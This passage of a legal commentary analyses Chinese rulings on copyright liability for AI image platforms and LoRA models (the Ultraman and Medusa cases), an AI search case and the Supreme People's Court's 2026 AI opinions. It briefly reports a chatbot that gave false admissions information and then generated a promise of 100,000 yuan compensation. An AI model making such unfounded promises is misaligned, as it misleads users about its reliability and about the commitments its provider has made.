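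- Ultraman is so famous that the infringement was easy to spot, and the company had put it on its own homepage.
- A LoRA model draws the same character accurately time after time, so the company could foresee infringing pictures.
- The company earned money from memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing models.
- Its user agreement said that it would not review uploads, and the evidence did not clearly show a complaint channel that users could easily find.

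The court contrasted the reliability of LoRA models with ordinary image generation, which it considered random and unpredictable. But Tab generated accurate pictures of Ultraman from the character's name alone, which weakens that contrast. A LoRA model matters more for lesser-known characters, which a base model may not be able to generate on its own.

After SCLA sued, the company blocked some of the content and began checking uploads for intellectual property problems. The court treated this as proof that the company could have done so earlier.

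The company had to pay 30,000 yuan, including SCLA's expenses, which was three times the Guangzhou award but a tenth of the claim. It also had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models and stop offering the models to users. Deleting the models was more effective than deleting the training pictures would have been.

SCLA had also asked the court to have all Ultraman-related material and data deleted. The Guangzhou court had refused a similar request because Tab's operator had not trained a model. The Hangzhou platform held users' training pictures, but the Hangzhou court also refused. It reasoned that users could lawfully keep pictures for their own study or enjoyment, and that some pictures might have come from the rights holder or its licensees.

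SCLA appealed on unfair competition, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. It held that unfair competition law should not be used to judge the same conduct again after a finding of copyright infringement. It also treated the measures the company took after the lawsuit as a sign that its business model was not meant to disrupt competition.

### The Medusa case

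In Shanghai the copyright owner sued both the platform and one of its users, Li. According to *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (Cai and Qiu, 2026), a law-firm guide for companies that train models, Li captured more than twenty pictures of Medusa, used the platform's training function to make two LoRA models from them, and published and sold the models. Other users could then generate pictures substantially similar to the character.

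According to HLC's *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the plaintiff claimed that the platform had hosted and recommended infringing models, including several of other characters from the series. The plaintiff wanted the platform to share liability for part of the compensation. The Jinshan District Court held on 3 November 2025 that Li had infringed and the platform had not. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court reached the same result on 29 April 2026.

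The appeal court found that the platform had provided only technical services and had not itself copied or distributed Medusa. It had also met its duty of care through these precautions:

- a reporting function on each model's page;
- a review of LoRA models before publication;
- blocking of plainly illegal content;
- prompt deletion, blocking or disconnection of links after a notice.

The review had missed Li's models. The court excused this because deciding whether their output was substantially similar to Medusa took considerable judgement, so ordinary attention would not have revealed the infringement. The character's name may have made the infringement harder to spot, since Medusa is also a figure from Greek myth whom anyone may draw, whereas "Ultraman" refers to one franchise. The excuse would be weaker for a model whose title also named the series.

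At a press conference on 13 November 2026, Jinshan judge Tang Ruoyu said that an AI platform does not have to pay compensation if it promptly removes or blocks infringing content after a notice (Shangguan News, *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书*, 2026). That is too broad as a summary of the case law, because the Hangzhou platform lost for infringement it should have known about without a notice.

The Jinshan court released a white paper at the same event. It had accepted 9,086 cases worth 7.89 billion yuan between January 2023 and September 2026, and both figures rose each year. These were disputes over services to businesses of every kind, so the totals do not measure how common AI copyright claims are. Tang described the Medusa case as Shanghai's first copyright case about a large AI model.

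### Whether training is itself copying

The Hangzhou Internet Court discussed training only when deciding what the platform had to delete. It reasoned that generative AI in principle uses existing works to learn their ideas, style and patterns, keeps them only temporarily and does not show them to the public. The court concluded that training can therefore be fair use, unless there is evidence that its purpose is to use a work's original expression, or that it interferes with the work's normal use or unreasonably harms the owner.

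The first exception seems to describe an Ultraman LoRA model exactly, since people train one to reproduce his appearance. The court's view is more useful to the developer of a general model, who may have no interest in any particular character.

The legal basis for treating training as a permitted use is uncertain. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists twelve permitted uses and allows any others that laws or administrative regulations provide for. Cai and Qiu argue that training fits none of these, so a court should not go on to consider whether it interferes with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harms the copyright owner. The main counterargument relies on a 2011 Supreme People's Court policy document that lets judges weigh four factors, similar to those in American fair use law, where innovation requires it. Lawyers disagree about whether this document can add to the statutory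 list.

The Hangzhou judgment is better described as a qualified opinion on whether training generative AI is fair use, although CMS calls it China's first to hold that such training is fair use. The appeal court expressly declined to review the point because SCLA had not appealed on it.

The Jinshan court was less lenient. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) of the law firm Han Kun report in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that the court found Li had reproduced Medusa's original expression both when capturing the pictures and when training, publishing and using the models. They infer that the court regarded assembling a training set as copying in itself.

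The appeal court upheld the finding against Li but changed the reasoning. It described the reproduction right as essentially a right to control the work's reappearance. A copy must fix the work in a form that can show it again, directly or indirectly. LoRA training leaves the base model unchanged and learns a small set of numerical adjustments. The court considered the adjustments a statistical compression of the Medusa pictures, not an encoding of them, and noted that a model will not necessarily reproduce the works it was trained on. Li's training therefore infringed the reproduction right only once the model, at a user's request, generated a picture substantially similar to Medusa.

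This is a sensible answer to whether the model is a copy, but it does not properly address the training pictures. Li's captured pictures were fixed copies that anyone could see by opening the files. Ye and colleagues draw a more useful distinction. They regard storing a lasting collection of works on a hard disk as copying, but not holding works briefly during processing and then deleting them.

The appeal court also said that copying is complete only when the output gives other people access to the work. This goes too far, because Article 24 exempts the use of published works for personal study, and much of that exemption would be unnecessary if a copy that nobody else saw did not count as copying.

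The Supreme People's Court considered whether AI training should be exempt from the need for copyright owners' permission while drafting its September 2026 opinions on AI disputes, but left the question open. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) summarises the arguments from the drafters' commentary. Supporters of an exemption compared training to human learning and said that getting permission from huge numbers of scattered owners would cost too much. Opponents answered that models sometimes reproduce their training data or compete with it, that commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment, and that the existing fair use rules cannot cover training. The court plans to guide judges through selected cases and answers to their questions before it makes a rule, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

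Users supplied the training material in the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, but Tab's users typed only prompts, so Cai and Qiu are wrong that users supplied it in all three image cases. They are right that no Chinese case has yet involved a developer whose general model was trained on lawfully obtained works and produces output that does not resemble any of them.

### Two providers that had done enough

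The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court also cleared the provider of an AI search engine, in a case that the Supreme People's Court publicised on 16 September 2026. The service used retrieval-augmented generation, which supplements a language model with material from outside sources. According to Beijing Daily's *AI搜索引擎搜出盗版视频，平台是否担责？最高法解读* (2026), a media company searched for two of its television dramas on 28 November 2024, and the top result for each was a link to a pirated copy on another company's file-sharing service. The media company complained on 5 December, and the provider deleted the results that day.

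A district court dismissed the claim in July 2025, and the appeal failed that December. The provider had not uploaded the links, so it had not infringed directly. It was not liable for helping either, because existing technology could not automatically recognise the infringing material, the provider had registered its algorithm with the authorities, and it had acted promptly on the complaint. The Supreme People's Court added that a search provider's duty of care should match the strength of its algorithms and data, and that such a provider bears a heavier burden of proving that its retrieval technology complies with the rules. The ruling offers little guidance on image generators, which do more than find existing files.

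In the other case, which was not about copyright, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot generated text promising 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer was wrong and suggesting that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. In December 2025, the court held that the promise did not bind the provider and that the provider was not at fault.

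The provider's warnings and standard safeguards were enough because the law did not require it to guarantee that every answer was accurate. But providers must review illegal content more strictly, CTILS reports. The ruling is of limited help to an image service because a copy of Ultraman is closer to illegal content than to an inaccurate answer.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on Hearing Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence According to Law"). Its 24 articles are guidance for every court in China, but they are not a formal judicial interpretation, which would have the force of law.

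Article 3 makes liability depend on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider, among other things, how autonomous the system is, what the developer and provider did to prevent infringement, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. This fits the Guangzhou court's approach to damages but is harder to reconcile with its finding of infringement without fault. However, the Civil Code paragraph that Article 3 cites concerns fault that causes harm, so a court could still order an operator to stop infringing without finding it at fault.

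Article 12, on copyright, requires courts dividing liability among developers, providers and users to consider the type of service, industry practice, the source of the training data, each party's role in producing the content, the precautions taken and the profits made, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that nobody escapes liability merely because AI generated the content, and that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care.

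Article 12 also divides the burden of proof. A copyright owner suing a developer or provider must offer initial evidence that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li Jian explained that outsiders cannot get this evidence. The rule would have helped SCLA if it had sued the developer behind Tab, but it would have helped little against Tab's operator, which had no training records to produce.

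Users are liable if they knew or should have known of an earlier work, used AI to generate something substantially similar, and have no reasonable defence. A Tianjin district court soon relied on this rule in a case about an animated drama that the defendant made by feeding another person's writing into an AI tool. The Tianjin High People's Court (2026) reports in *AI漫剧一键生成，随意使用他人文字作品算不算侵权？* that the parties settled, and that the defendant deleted the drama and paid compensation. The district court treated the drama as an adaptation, though the Jinshan court had refused to treat pictures generated directly by AI as adaptations.

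The opinions are less clear about the safe harbour. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) presents it as a general rule for generative AI providers, which cannot foresee what users will type or review every result. Article 7, however, introduces the rule for harm to reputation, privacy and other personality rights. It then covers users who maliciously induce a system to generate infringing content, but does not expressly limit that part to personality rights. This ambiguity may not matter much for copyright, because Article 1195 of the Civil Code already covers all kinds of online infringement. The Hangzhou and Shanghai courts applied the safe harbour test without relying on the opinions.

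### How far the facts explain the results

The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings differ mostly because of their facts. Both platforms hosted LoRA models that users had trained, but only the Shanghai platform reviewed them before publication, and the Hangzhou platform had promoted its Ultraman models. The Shanghai plaintiff also complained of recommendations, so the facts may differ less than the outcomes suggest.

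The facts explain less of the difference between those rulings and the Guangzhou one. On Tab, the user typed little more than a name. In the later cases, users chose the pictures, trained the models and published them, so both courts could treat the users rather than the platform as the main infringers.

But the later platforms also generated pictures. Once a LoRA model was online, another user could type a prompt and receive a new likeness, much as on Tab. If operating the generator made Tab's operator a copier, the same reasoning should apply to the other two platforms when they generated a picture. SCLA's framing of its Hangzhou claim partly explains the difference. It relied mainly on the network communication right, so the main question was who had put the files online. The Shanghai appeal ruling is harder to reconcile with Guangzhou. The Shanghai court held that the copying happened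 at output, but that the platform whose service produced the output had copied nothing. The two courts probably disagree about who makes a generated picture.

Tab's operator would have struggled to win under the Shanghai approach too, because it had neither a complaint channel nor an effective filter. But SCLA would have had a harder case to prove, because contributory infringement requires someone else to have infringed. The only user in evidence was SCLA's own tester, who was acting for the company that held the Ultraman licence. The court would have had to infer that other members had requested the same pictures, since Tab showed each picture only to the person who asked for it, whereas the users' models in the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases were on public display.
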